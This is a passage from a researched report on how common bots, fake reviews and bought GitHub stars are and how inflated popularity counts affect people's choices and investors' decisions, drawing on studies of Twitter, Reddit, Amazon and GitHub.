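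The difference became a legal matter in 2022. That May, Musk put his purchase of Twitter (now X) on hold until he saw support for the 5% figure, and in July his lawyers tried to end the deal, complaining that Twitter hadn't provided enough information. Musk said that Twitter checked a random sample of only 100 accounts. If so, finding five fakes would have been consistent with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief executive, said that reviewers checked thousands of accounts each quarter. Musk completed the purchase in October without the public seeing the data.

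Gallwitz and Kreil think the usual academic method could never have answered this question. To decide whether an account is a bot, a classifier needs an assumption about how common bots are, which is what the researcher wants to find out. Botometer's basic score assumed that about half of accounts were bots. A more conservative version assumed 15%, a figure taken from an earlier version of Botometer. Moving the threshold has the same effect as changing the assumption, so a researcher can get almost any answer. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* found that 48% of the accounts in a sample of activist Twitter were bots. It acknowledged that any fixed threshold is a simplification, so it repeated the analysis at several others.

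They also tried to replicate a study that found 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same tool and threshold 20 months later, they got 51.8%. It seems unlikely that the real share had grown fivefold while the parties were losing followers.

Gallwitz and Kreil then checked hundreds of flagged accounts by hand, from this and other studies, and didn't find a single social bot. This is strong evidence that the lists consisted mostly of humans, but weaker evidence that bots were rare, because Gallwitz and Kreil were looking only for automated accounts that pose as people to sway opinion, a much narrower category than automated accounts in general. People are also bad at spotting bots. Ng and Carley cite a study in which security students did about as well as random guessing.

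The correction formula works even when a tool like Botometer gives bots and humans overlapping scores, provided someone has measured the tool's error rates on a random sample of the same population. Their argument about circularity therefore also goes a little too far when they conclude from the overlap that such tools are hardly any use for estimating prevalence. Studies of Twitter seldom measured error rates this way, and doing so has since become much harder.

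### What happened when the data closed

Most academic research on bots is about Twitter, because Twitter made its data freely available. Moore reviewed 333 academic publications on bots and false accounts from 2009 to 2020, and 77% of them relied wholly or mainly on Twitter. Only 15 analysed Facebook or Instagram, although Facebook was more than ten times Twitter's size.

That supply ended in 2023. Botometer's records, used in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026), show that public checks of accounts fell from about 520 a day in June to zero by early July as Twitter tightened access to its data. Botometer returned in September 2024, but only with old scores. The data in Ng and Carley's 2025 paper also came through Twitter's old interface and cover events such as the 2019 Canadian election and the 2020 US election, so the paper describes Twitter before Musk owned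 it and before the public had chatbots.

This leaves the platforms' own numbers, which outsiders can't check. Facebook warns that its true figures may differ significantly from its estimates. When Moore wrote, Snapchat and LinkedIn acknowledged having duplicate or inauthentic accounts but gave no numbers, and Instagram provided no information. Moore argues for independent audits and points out that the EU's Digital Services Act does not require platforms to count their fake accounts.

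The totals that platforms publish for removed accounts don't show how many fakes there are, though journalists often report them as if they did. *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*, from the trade site PPC Land, compares that total to 43% of the world's population. But if each of those accounts had lasted one day, only about 10 million would have existed at any one time. Removals can rise because there are more fakes or because the platform got better at catching them. Meta also leaves out sign-up attempts that it blocks, so the total would also change if Meta started stopping fakes earlier or later.

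### AI-written text on Reddit

Reddit, a collection of discussion forums called subreddits, also began charging for data access in July 2023, but large public archives of its posts still exist. Researchers have used them to study how much of the writing comes from language models, which is a separate question from how many accounts are bots.

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) analysed comments from 51 popular subreddits between January 2022 and December 2024. It included only comments of at least 250 tokens (somewhat under 200 words), which left 9 million of the original 38 million. The study used Fast-DetectGPT, which compares how predictable a text is to a language model with how predictable slightly altered versions are. Machine writing tends to stand out on this test. A comment counted as machine-written only if the detector gave it a probability of at least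 99%.

Under these rules, machine-written text made up a small share almost everywhere. The highest monthly share was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023. The share peaked at 7.69% in a men's fashion forum, 6.33% in r/askscience and 1.28% in r/politics. La Cava and colleagues regard their figures as conservative, and lowering the cut-off from 99% to 95% doubled the estimate. They cite another study, which ran a different detector on 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and classed about 2.5% as AI-generated.

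Unlike the Twitter studies, the Reddit data provide a rough false-positive rate for the detector. Hardly anyone was posting chatbot text before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the text flagged in early 2022 was probably written by people. In most of the subreddits, the first measurable rise in flagged text came that November, which suggests that the detector was picking up actual chatbot text.

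Unlike in the other subreddits, the detector was already flagging comments in r/teenagers before ChatGPT. La Cava and colleagues found that these comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, which they attribute to earlier, cruder text generators. But a detector that reacts to predictability might also flag teenagers who paste the same joke repeatedly. The record peak of 8.46% is therefore probably the least trustworthy number in the study.

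The study also compared votes on machine-written comments with votes on other comments. In 76 of 102 comparisons, each within one subreddit and one month, there was no consistent difference. Machine text scored higher in 25, seven of them in r/teenagers, and lower in one. The comparisons didn't adjust for topic or for how well known the author was. At a minimum, users did not reliably vote down machine text, so low scores are a poor way to filter it out.

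The data end in December 2024, so the estimates may not hold for the models people use now. The findings also don't apply to sites with short posts, because the detector needs long texts.

### Bots that people notice and bots that they don't

Another approach uses reports from users. On Reddit, people reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to accounts they take to be automated, and two websites have tallied these replies. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the London School of Economics, sorts the 3,389 accounts with at least ten such votes into 18 types by behaviour. Most are harmless or useful, such as those that moderate forums, look up anime titles or write in mock Shakespearean English.

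The number of active bots in this group peaked during the Covid-19 pandemic and started to fall in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit began charging for data access. Part of the decline may come from the method, because recent bots have had less time to collect ten votes. Reddit's official moderation bot, AutoModerator, has posted over 600 million comments since 2015 and is now far more active than all the others combined.

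Sun and colleagues say they probably undercount covert, malicious bots, which may delete their accounts before reaching ten votes. More basically, a bot that passes for human gets no votes at all. The list is a good count of bots that don't hide, but it can't show whether the number of hidden bots is growing.

A University of Zurich experiment suggests that users can miss AI-written comments. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers posted more than 1,700 of them on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, without telling the users or moderators. Some of the accounts claimed invented life histories, including that of a rape survivor. The moderators found out when the researchers told them, although Reddit later said that its systems had detected many of the accounts. The comments were a tiny share of what the forum's users wrote in those months, so even a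 perfect detector would have measured a prevalence close to zero.

People who check for bots tend to check conspicuous accounts. Elmas removed bulk users from Botometer's records, leaving about 1.2 million checks by members of the public between September 2020 and June 2023. The typical checked account was nearly four years old and had 591 followers, compared with two years and 154 followers for a typical active account. Political and cryptocurrency accounts were over-represented, and fans of Korean pop music were under-represented. Names ending in a long string of digits, the popular stereotype of a bot, were barely more common among checked accounts (9.6%) than among others (8.8%). The account checked by the most people in a single day was Musk's, with 217 on 5 August 2022.

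Public suspicion was somewhat informative. By August 2026, Twitter had suspended 22.3% of the accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, compared with about 13% of checked accounts in general. But people checked accounts that posted a lot, often just after a burst of activity. They would have no reason to suspect an account created only to follow, like or vote.

### What the estimates support

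The ranges below are the best available for each measure. They can't be averaged or combined, because each has a different denominator.

| What is counted | Estimate | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic from software of any kind | 53% | The web, 2025 |
| Daily users that the platform considers fake | 4–5% | Facebook, second half of 2025 |
| Active accounts that a detector classed as bots | 9–15% | English-language Twitter, 2015–16 |
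| Accounts in a particular conversation that a detector classed as bots | 9–48% | Twitter, various topics, before the 2023 data closure |
| Posts from accounts that a detector classed as bots | 11% | Twitter, Covid-19 vaccines |
| Long comments that a strict detector classed as machine-written | 1–8% at monthly peaks, depending on the forum | 51 subreddits, 2022–24 |
| Likes, votes and follows that are fake | No reliable figure | All platforms together |

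The missing figure in the last row matters most for popularity counts, and the share of accounts that are fake can't replace it. Suppose 5% of accounts are fake. About 1% of likes would be fake if each fake account gave a fifth as many likes as a genuine one, but about 51% would be fake if each gave twenty times as many.

Detectors built for posts don't help much in measuring fake engagement, since Botometer couldn't score an account that had never tweeted. Counting bots would also miss people who are paid to click. Some researchers have produced estimates for single sites, as He and colleagues did for GitHub stars, and others have bought fake likes to see how many a platform removes. Neither kind of study gives a rate that readers could apply to any given count on another site.

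## Do inflated counts and fake reviews change what people choose?

Randomised experiments show that inflated counts and fake reviews change people's choices, with effects ranging from barely detectable to a doubling. Sales records alone can't show this, since a product with many good reviews may sell well because it is good. Experimenters avoid this problem by changing a count at random while keeping the product the same.

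### The same songs in eight separate markets

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started from zero, so the experiment ran the same market eight times. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity with the visitors who saw no counts.

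Visible counts made success more unequal. In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than they did among visitors who chose without counts. Success also became harder to predict, since a song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, where the site listed songs from most to least downloaded instead of scattering them over a grid. Visitors there saw the most downloaded songs first, so part of the increase probably came from the songs' position on the page, not the counts.

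Quality still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. All the counts in these experiments were genuine, and the worlds diverged because different people happened to arrive early. Someone who buys a song's first few hundred downloads is buying the early lead that songs in these experiments got by chance.

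### One false vote

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of false votes on a live news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 comments a false up-vote, a false down-vote or no false vote. The next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than if it had received no false vote. These comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average.

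The effect of false down-votes didn't last. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that they attracted some further down-votes, but also prompted other users to up-vote, and that these corrections outweighed the damage. On this site, inflating your own comments would therefore have worked better than attacking someone else's. That may not hold elsewhere, because users of this site tended to vote up anyway. Duncan Watts, who worked on the music experiment, told MIT News that such a habit would help to explain the difference between false up-votes and false down-votes.

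The effect also varied by subject, and no one has a good explanation for why. False up-votes led to more up-votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, general news or "fun" stories.

### Early success on Kickstarter

Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues tested whether an arbitrary head start can attract money as well as up-votes. They picked 200 new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had no donors yet, and made a small donation to 100 of them, chosen at random. Healy (2014) quotes the results in *Success breeds success up to a point*. Other donors later supported 70% of the projects that had received the initial donation and 39% of those that hadn't. Projects that had received it averaged 2.49 later donations, compared with 1.11 for the rest.

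The team found similar effects when it gave random reviews on the site Epinions a "very helpful" rating and when it gave random Wikipedia editors an award. Adding a dozen signatures to new petitions on Change.org had a weaker long-term effect. A later replication with 400 petitions, *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, found that extra signatures attracted more signatures, but not many.

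Gifts after the first added little. In a second Kickstarter test, 32% of projects with no gift found another donor, compared with 74% of those with one gift and 87% of those with four. The difference between one and four was not statistically significant. Kang said in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) that the initial boost is what matters, and that help has much more effect on those who start with very little. Faking is also cheapest for projects with no donors, since they need only one fake donation.

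Finding another donor is not the same as getting funded, however. The gifts made no difference to how many projects reached their funding goals.

### Do crowds correct a false count?

Van de Rijt (2019) argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that a false lead can sustain itself only if the share of newcomers who choose the leading option is at least as large as the share they see. In the paper's example, 95% of early users chose the worse of two packages, although only 15% of people would prefer it if they saw no counts. If the next users give equal weight to the count and to their own judgment, 55% of them will choose the worse package. That is still a majority, but it is smaller than 95%, so the lead shrinks, later users see a weaker signal, and the better package eventually overtakes it.

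By that standard, most of the experiments show crowds correcting themselves. Salganik and Watts ran the music site again in 2008 and, partway through, reversed the chart in two worlds, so that the least downloaded song appeared at the top with the best song's count and the best song appeared at the bottom. Van de Rijt reanalysed the 20 pairs of songs in which this swap had put the worse song ahead, and found that the false lead shrank in every pair. Among later visitors in one world, even the best song, at the bottom of a long list, got about as many downloads as the worst song (75 to 74). In the other world it got many more (99 to 58). The experiment ended while the correction was still under way.

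Van de Rijt tested whether later choices would eventually correct a false lead by asking 5,068 people online to choose between pairs of things such as wallpapers, song clips and environmental proposals. Among those who saw no counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option of each pair. Other participants saw counts that began with a false lead of about 93% for that option. The first 100 of them chose it about half the time, so the false count swayed people. But the lead shrank as more people chose, and in all seven pairs the option preferred by people who saw no counts ended up ahead.

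This qualifies the music experiment more than it contradicts it. Van de Rijt accepts that visible counts exaggerate differences in quality, so that a slightly better song can become a far bigger hit. He disputes only that counts alone can keep a worse option ahead of a better one permanently. He also grants that a manipulator may profit before the correction, and a seller of bad headphones needs only a few weeks of strong sales to do so.

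### Bought reviews on Amazon

*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the sellers also paid a commission, averaging $6.24. Because the recruits had bought the products, Amazon labelled their reviews as verified purchases.

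During a fake-review campaign, a product's average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, its new reviews per week nearly doubled, and its sales went from about 16 to about 20 units a week. The rise in ratings started to fade after two weeks, but the extra sales lasted for more than four. These figures don't prove that the reviews increased sales, because many of the sellers cut prices and advertised more at the same time, and some of the extra sales were the recruited reviewers' own refunded purchases.

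Amazon gave He and colleagues a better test in mid-March 2020, when it suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge gained few or no reviews from it. Products whose sellers recruited at other times improved their sales rank by about 16% relative to that group, which is like moving from 1,000th place to 840th. Recruits presumably bought both sets of products, so their own purchases should mostly cancel out. The researchers checked that the two groups were similar in other ways, but they couldn't check for differences that the data don't record.

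Once the recruiting stopped, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose. The average weekly rating dropped from 4.4 to 4.1 over eight weeks. Some drop is inevitable when the bought five-star reviews stop, but 4.1 is also lower than the 4.3 that these products were getting before their campaigns, which suggests that the new customers were disappointed. New products with few reviews gained more at first and then fell back in much the same way, so the data don't support the defence that a good but unknown product can buy a few reviews to get noticed and then keep its sales.

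Amazon eventually deleted roughly half of these products' reviews, but the average delay was more than 100 days, as estimated by He and colleagues, while the average campaign lasted 23 days.

### What fake reviews cost shoppers

Sales data can show that fake reviews work, but not what each buyer would have chosen without them. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022) had 10,000 people in the UK shop on a copy of Amazon for headphones, a dashboard camera or a cordless vacuum cleaner. Each person chose one of five equally priced products and had a chance of receiving it free. The consumer group Which?, which funded the research, had tested all five products and rated one a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and three mediocre. Shoppers didn't see these ratings.

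Inflating the star rating of the Don't Buy product, the worst of the five on offer, made people 5.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, an increase of 55%. That implies that about one shopper in ten chose it when all the reviews were informative. Adding fake written reviews raised the share by roughly another 6 points, to about 22%. Shoppers choosing at random would have picked it 20% of the time, so with the fakes in place, the reviews no longer helped people avoid it.

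To put a price on the mistakes, Akesson and colleagues asked 1,000 other people what they would pay for each product if they had accurate information about it. By this measure, fake stars and fake text together cost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar spent. That figure is for a page where one of the five products is bad and has fake reviews, so it shouldn't be applied to all online shopping.

Frequent online shoppers were more affected by fake reviews than others, perhaps because they spent less time on the task. People who didn't trust reviews lost 8 cents per dollar, compared with 13 cents for those who did. A warning at the top of the page, with tips for spotting fakes, cut the losses by 44%. With the warning, fewer people chose the Don't Buy product and more chose the mediocre ones, but the number choosing the Best Buy did not rise.

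Gandhi and colleagues, whose model of Amazon also allows for mistrust and price competition, attributed most of the harm to fake reviews misleading shoppers into worse purchases. In their simulations, fake reviews moved sales from honest to dishonest sellers and eventually hurt Amazon too. But Amazon has little short-term incentive to remove them. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the study found that quietly deleting fakes is the worst policy for the platform's short-run revenue, because it cuts sales of the inflated products without making anybody trust the ratings more.

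### Who buys fake reviews

A seller who refunds a recruit loses the cost of making the product, plus tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission. The seller gains if the review brings in enough ordinary sales to cover that. Let m be the seller's margin, the share of the price left after production costs. In product categories where Amazon takes 8%, He and colleagues calculate that the number of ordinary sales needed to pay for one fake review is

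(1.175 − m) / (m − 0.08).

Take two gadgets that both sell for $25. If one costs $20 to make, a fake review has to bring in 8.1 extra sales to pay for itself. If the other is a shoddier version that costs $15 to make, 2.4 sales are enough. So the arithmetic favours fake reviews for cheaply made goods, even before anyone considers scruples. (It leaves out the risk of punishment, and the possibility that good products turn attention into sales more easily.)

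The products in their sample didn't look suspicious. They had plenty of reviews, and their average ratings were slightly higher than those of comparable products. Few were truly new, and almost none came from well-known brands.

Two earlier studies that He and colleagues summarise also link fake reviews to small, independent businesses. Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotel reviews on Expedia and TripAdvisor and found signs of manipulation at independent hotels whose owners had only one property, which they argue have the most to gain from it. Luca and Zervas used reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as a stand-in for fake ones, and found more of them at restaurants that were independent, had low ratings or faced many close competitors. Chains have less use for fake reviews, presumably because customers already know what to expect from them.

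Competition can also lead businesses to post bad reviews of their rivals. The risk is lower on Amazon, where a business has to pay a rival full price for a product to post a verified review of it, and customers put off by the review may go to a third seller.

### AI-written reviews and AI shoppers

Language models can write convincing reviews at almost no cost. *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found that people could tell genuine product reviews from machine-written ones 50.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

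Using chatbots to write fake reviews may change less than it seems to. One group of Akesson's shoppers saw sloppy fakes, some with an admission that the seller had paid for them, and these had similar effects to the polished ones. In the Facebook market, most recruits wrote their reviews in return for only a free product. The seller was really paying for a purchase from an American account with a history of reviews, which a chatbot can't supply. Chatbots should matter more on sites where people can post a review without buying anything.

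AI agents can also choose products for people. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents shop on a mock website and randomly varied each product's price, position, rating and number of reviews. Like people, the agents favoured products with higher ratings and more reviews, but some models responded to these much more strongly than others. The agents also favoured products that the platform endorsed. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may weigh these factors differently.

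Agents could make shopping more resistant to fake reviews, since they can read every review and look for independent tests. But they could also make errors more uniform. Van de Rijt's crowds recovered because some people ignored the count and chose the better option. If a million shoppers use the same model and it relies too heavily on star ratings, there may be few dissenters to start the correction.

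### What makes the effect strong or weak

People follow a false count much less when they can check quality for themselves. This is easy to see in the older laboratory studies that Van de Rijt reviewed, because participants in all of them saw nearly unanimous support for one option.

| What people had to judge | How far they followed the others |
|---|---|
| Which line matches another in length, when everyone else gives the same wrong answer | 37% gave the wrong answer |
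| The same, when one other person gives the right answer | 9% gave the wrong answer |
| A wine against the same wine with vinegar in it, which earlier tasters had rated higher | 17% preferred the one with vinegar |
| Two identical wines, one of which earlier tasters had rated higher | 66% preferred that one |
| Which of two hidden urns a single coloured ball came from, when about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong | 77% guessed wrong |

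Anyone can detect vinegar by tasting it, but people learn little about an urn's contents from drawing a single ball. Most online purchases fall somewhere in between. Akesson's shoppers could read the product descriptions but couldn't try the headphones. Free software is easier to try, which may be one reason an experiment with bought GitHub stars found no effect.

The effect of a count also depends on what it measures. The number of signatures on a petition is weak evidence that its cause is a good one, and people seem to give it little weight. In an experiment by Margetts and colleagues, 67% of participants were willing to sign petitions that showed over a million signatures, compared with 62% for petitions that showed fewer than 100.

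Adding more fakes soon stops making the next person easier to persuade, as the Kickstarter donations showed, but a larger false lead takes much longer to wear off. Van de Rijt's experiment began with 100 to 138 false choices for the worse option, and then nearly 3,500 people made real choices. If later users always gave the count as much weight as his first 100 participants did, the worse option would lose its lead after nearly six real choices for every choice in the starting totals. At that rate, a package with 2,000 bought stars would stay ahead of a better rival with 150 until about 12,000 developers had chosen between them, which would take about ten years at 100 developers a month. Most of those developers would choose the better package anyway, but up to 13 in every 100 would choose the worse one because of the stars.

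The effect is strongest when the count determines what people see. In another version of his experiment, Van de Rijt showed participants only the options that two randomly drawn predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the participant had no choice. The worse option stayed ahead for good in two of the seven pairs, which never happened when everyone could see both options.

A ranked list is a milder case, because people can still scroll down. In the music experiment with songs in random order, the later downloads in the eight worlds had an average rank correlation with quality of 0.78, almost the same as the 0.79 that van de Rijt calculated for visitors who saw no counts. With songs sorted by downloads, the correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.75 for visitors who saw no counts, so more correction was still needed. That list had only 48 songs, whereas a shopper who searches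 Amazon may face thousands of products. During the fake-review campaigns on Amazon, a product's position number in the search results fell by about a third, equivalent to moving from 150th place to 100th. The improvement lasted for weeks after the increase in its weekly ratings had faded.

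## What happens to investment guided by GitHub stars and token activity?

Venture investors use GitHub stars mostly to decide which startups deserve a closer look. Fake stars are cheap enough that a startup could buy enough of them to influence that decision, but no study has shown a startup winning funding because of them.

### How investors use star counts

Many startups that make tools for developers give their core software away on GitHub. In *So How Many Stars Is Enough?*, Segall (2023), a partner at the venture firm Redpoint, collected figures on 80 such companies. At least 49 of the 69 that raised a seed round, usually a startup's first sizeable outside investment, had no revenue at the time, so investors had to look for other signs of demand. According to Segall, many venture firms write programs that search GitHub for fast-growing projects, most often using stars as the metric. Firms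 also put charts of star growth in their internal investment memos.

Redpoint's benchmarks come from this dataset. Of the 69 seed companies, 54 had already released their projects, and the median project had 2,850 stars. At the Series A, the next and larger round, the median was 4,980. Star counts grew by an average of 7.9% a month between the two rounds, and Redpoint tells its companies that about 10% is best in class. *Series A fundraising for an open source company*, by another venture firm, Unusual Ventures, reports that among 67 companies, the top tenth grew by more than 12% a month. The firm advises founders to track growth because a star total doesn't fall when people lose interest.

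Every company in Segall's data got funded, so the medians can't show how many stars a startup needs, or whether startups with 2,850 stars do better than startups with 500. Many of the counts also date from the day a company announced its funding, which can be well after investors made their decision, so Segall calls them upper bounds. The Linux Foundation's *The State of Commercial Open Source 2025* (2025) reports a 60% jump in stars after funding. If all of that jump came before the announcement, a project with 2,850 stars on the day of the announcement would have had about 1,800 when investors committed.

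Segall compares a high star count to a good CV, which can get someone an interview but not the job. At the seed stage, stars are often enough evidence of user interest, though a startup also needs a convincing team and market. By the Series A, investors want to see downloads and companies that rely on the software.

Droesch, Karp and colleagues explain in *Measuring the engagement of an open source software community* that their firm, Bessemer, pays little attention to stars because people can game them and because they spike with big press releases. Bessemer instead counts the people who contribute to a project each month, such as by reporting a bug, commenting or submitting code. At Redpoint, Senthilkumar lists about 2,000 stars as a sign of early adopters, alongside about 50 contributors and at least one fork for every 20 stars. A founder who bought only stars would fall short on forks.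 However, He and colleagues found a group of GitHub accounts that did little except star and fork, and they suspect these belong to merchants who sell both.

Star growth is even easier to fake than a star total. Suppose a project has 500 genuine stars and gains 20 a month, or 4%. If its owner buys 50 more in one month, growth rises to 14%, enough for the top tenth in Unusual Ventures' data. At 10 cents a star, the lowest price that He and colleagues found in July 2024, those 50 stars would cost $5.

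### GitHub activity and startup funding

The largest study of GitHub and startup funding is about what startups do on GitHub rather than the stars they receive. Conti, Peukert and Roche (2025), in *Beefing IT Up for Your Investor?*, linked funding records for 160,065 US startups to their GitHub activity. They matched startups that used GitHub with similar ones that didn't, and compared how each group's chances of funding changed over time. Early-stage startups became substantially more likely to get funded after they began to engage with open source communities. The link was weaker for startups that used GitHub only for internal work.

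Conti and colleagues measured the startups' own engagement, not the stars other people gave them, so their result can't show whether stars, real or fake, attract investors. They think an important reason for the link between engagement and funding is that open source communities give startups outside knowledge that helps them build a product.

The study's title raises the possibility that some startups' GitHub activity is for show. An earlier version (Roche, 2021) has some evidence consistent with this, describing startups that increase their GitHub activity in the twelve months before their first funding round and reduce it in the twelve months after. But a startup that needs a working product before it can raise money would follow the same pattern.

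### How StarScout detects fake stars

To find out how common fake stars are, He and colleagues built a tool called StarScout and ran it on GitHub's public event records from July 2019 to December 2024, which include 326 million stars. StarScout looks for both throwaway accounts and groups of accounts that star projects for one customer after another. The researchers reasoned that sellers can make their accounts look realistic but need one of these two kinds to deliver stars on time.

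The sign of a throwaway account, which He and colleagues call the low-activity signature, is that it has starred exactly one project and done at most one other thing, in the same project on the same day. Some real people also sign up, star something and never return, so StarScout ignores these accounts unless a project has at least 50 suspected fake stars, which is often the smallest number merchants sell.

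Reused accounts produce a lockstep signature, in which the same group keeps starring the same projects at about the same time. StarScout looks for groups of at least 50 accounts and at least 10 projects. At least half of the accounts (25 in a group of 50) must have starred each project within a 30-day window, which can differ from project to project. Twenty-five unrelated accounts could easily star the same new project in one month, but they are unlikely to do the same for nine others. StarScout finds the groups with CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook has used against fake likes. CopyCatch starts from a few projects and enlarges the group step by step, so it can miss some groups.

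These two searches found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 projects. But an account that stars projects for money may also star famous ones to look normal, and the owners of those projects have done nothing wrong. StarScout's final step therefore keeps only projects that appear to have benefited from a campaign. A project must have had at least one month in which it received more than 50 suspected stars and these made up more than half of that month's stars. Suspected stars must also exceed 10% of its all-time total. This leaves 18,617 projects and 3.81 million stars. The other 2.2 million stars may well be fake, but they aren't evidence that the projects that received them ran a campaign.

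He and colleagues tested StarScout on a network of 847 malware projects that security researchers had already exposed. It found 81% of the projects and 76% of the 15,672 accounts involved. Because this test didn't measure how often StarScout wrongly flags projects or accounts, they also checked how many of those it flagged had since disappeared from GitHub, and did the same for a random sample.

| | All suspected | After the final step | Random sample |
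|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fake stars | 6.0 million | 3.81 million | Not applicable |
| Projects | 26,254 | 18,617 | 10,000 |
| Projects since deleted | 70% | 90% | 5% |
| Accounts since deleted | 19% | 57% | 4% |

The gap between 90% and 5% is strong evidence that something was wrong with most of the flagged projects, but much weaker evidence about startups. GitHub deletes malware, but a real company would probably keep its page whether it had bought stars or StarScout had flagged it by mistake. He and colleagues point out that even if StarScout were right about 99% of projects, it would wrongly flag about 180, so they avoid naming any that aren't obviously malicious.

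StarScout's rules also exclude the kind of purchase that should worry investors most. If a startup with 3,000 genuine stars buys 300 more, only 9% of its total is fake, so the final step drops the startup even if StarScout detects every bought star.

### Who gets the fake stars

Suspected fake stars never made up more than about 1% of the stars given on GitHub in a month. Yet in July 2024, 16.66% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars (3,499 projects) had run fake star campaigns. As in the earlier threshold example, fake stars can be rare overall but common near a cut-off, and many merchants sell at least 50 stars at a time. An investor scanning for new projects on the rise would encounter a share closer to the higher figure. A scan for projects with 2,000 stars would exclude most of the campaign projects, because they had only about 205 suspected fake stars each on average.

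Most of the campaigns seem to have promoted malware. He et al. couldn't inspect the files of the 90% of projects that have disappeared, so they inferred the contents from similar projects still online and from the projects' names, which often promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. About 84% of all the campaign projects were active for less than ten days, which is too short to help raise money.

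They also sorted about 580 of the 1,783 surviving projects by hand. Spam and phishing made up 22.6%, AI projects 16.6% and blockchain projects 13.1%. Many of the AI projects were code for academic papers or products from startups. Scaling up from the sample gives roughly 280 surviving AI projects with fake-star campaigns, and only some belong to companies that might seek investment. Startups therefore account for a small share of the fake stars that StarScout can detect, though they may account for a larger share of the ones it misses.

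Few of the campaigns reached a wide audience. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects appeared in an archive of GitHub's Trending page, which lists currently popular projects. The archive covers just five programming languages, so the true number is probably higher. He and colleagues take this as a sign that GitHub's ranking filters out most fakes, although many campaigns may have been too small to qualify. Of the 78 projects, 25 were AI projects, the largest group.

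Real use was also rare. Only 229 of the campaign projects had published packages that developers could install from the main registries, and 70% of those packages weren't used by any other package in the registry. An investor who checked the registries would often have seen that the stars didn't reflect adoption.

### Do bought stars attract real attention?

He and colleagues also tested whether fake stars bring in real ones. They used a regression to relate each project's new real stars in a month to its real and fake stars from earlier months, allowing for lasting differences between projects.

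| A 1% increase in | Real stars one month later | Two months later | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| Fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

By these estimates, for two months fake stars attract about a fifth as much extra attention as real ones, and then their effect turns negative. This compares percentages, so it doesn't mean that one fake star is worth a fifth of a real one.

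The regression doesn't prove that fake stars caused either change. For example, He et al. note that an inexperienced, short-sighted maintainer might both buy stars and fail to keep users interested. The short-term gain is also doubtful because the analysis treats any star that StarScout didn't flag as "real". If a seller delivers an order over two months and StarScout misses the later stars, they look like genuine interest attracted by the earlier ones.

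A randomised experiment avoids the first problem. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) took 622 packages that had just appeared on Python's official index in April 2023 and picked 100 at random to receive extra stars. People the researchers knew starred all 100, and the researchers also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of them. By the end, the typical package among those 25 had 69 more stars than the typical untreated package, and the typical package among the other 75 had 20 more.

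The stars had no detectable effect on downloads over the next five months. The treated packages also didn't gain more forks, bug reports, code contributions or genuine stars. The lack of extra genuine stars conflicts with the short-term gain in the regression, though the experiment used fewer stars than many real campaigns.

Twenty-five packages is a small group, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have detected something as subtle as a single organisation adopting a package. When they checked again later, the median for the larger-dose group had dropped from about 70 stars to 22, which suggests that GitHub had removed the bought stars. The stars also couldn't influence anyone who installed a package without looking at its GitHub page.

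Their second experiment was much larger and inflated download counts instead of stars. They randomly chose 4,823 of 23,965 packages and had a script download each one 100 times. A month later, the median treated package was 75 downloads ahead of the median untreated one, and the gap stayed between 72 and 75 for four months. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap was −0.1 to 0.1 downloads a day, so the script's downloads didn't lead to further downloads.

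That result rules out a lasting benefit only for the typical package. Average downloads depend heavily on a few very popular packages, and the interval for that average ran from −2,513 to 4,211 a day, so the experiment can't rule out a large lasting benefit for a few packages.

### Why investors may react differently

A developer who looks at a star count to judge whether a package works can install it and find out. An investor wants to know whether many other people will use it, so popularity is part of what the investor is paying for. Fake stars misstate that popularity, and the investor can't check it by trying the software.

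The star counts also differ. Shen and colleagues added at most about 70 stars to packages that mostly had none, whereas the median seed company in Segall's data had 2,850. Unless it is designed to check where stars came from, a program that searches GitHub for fast growth will pick up a project with bought stars, even if those stars wouldn't persuade a person.

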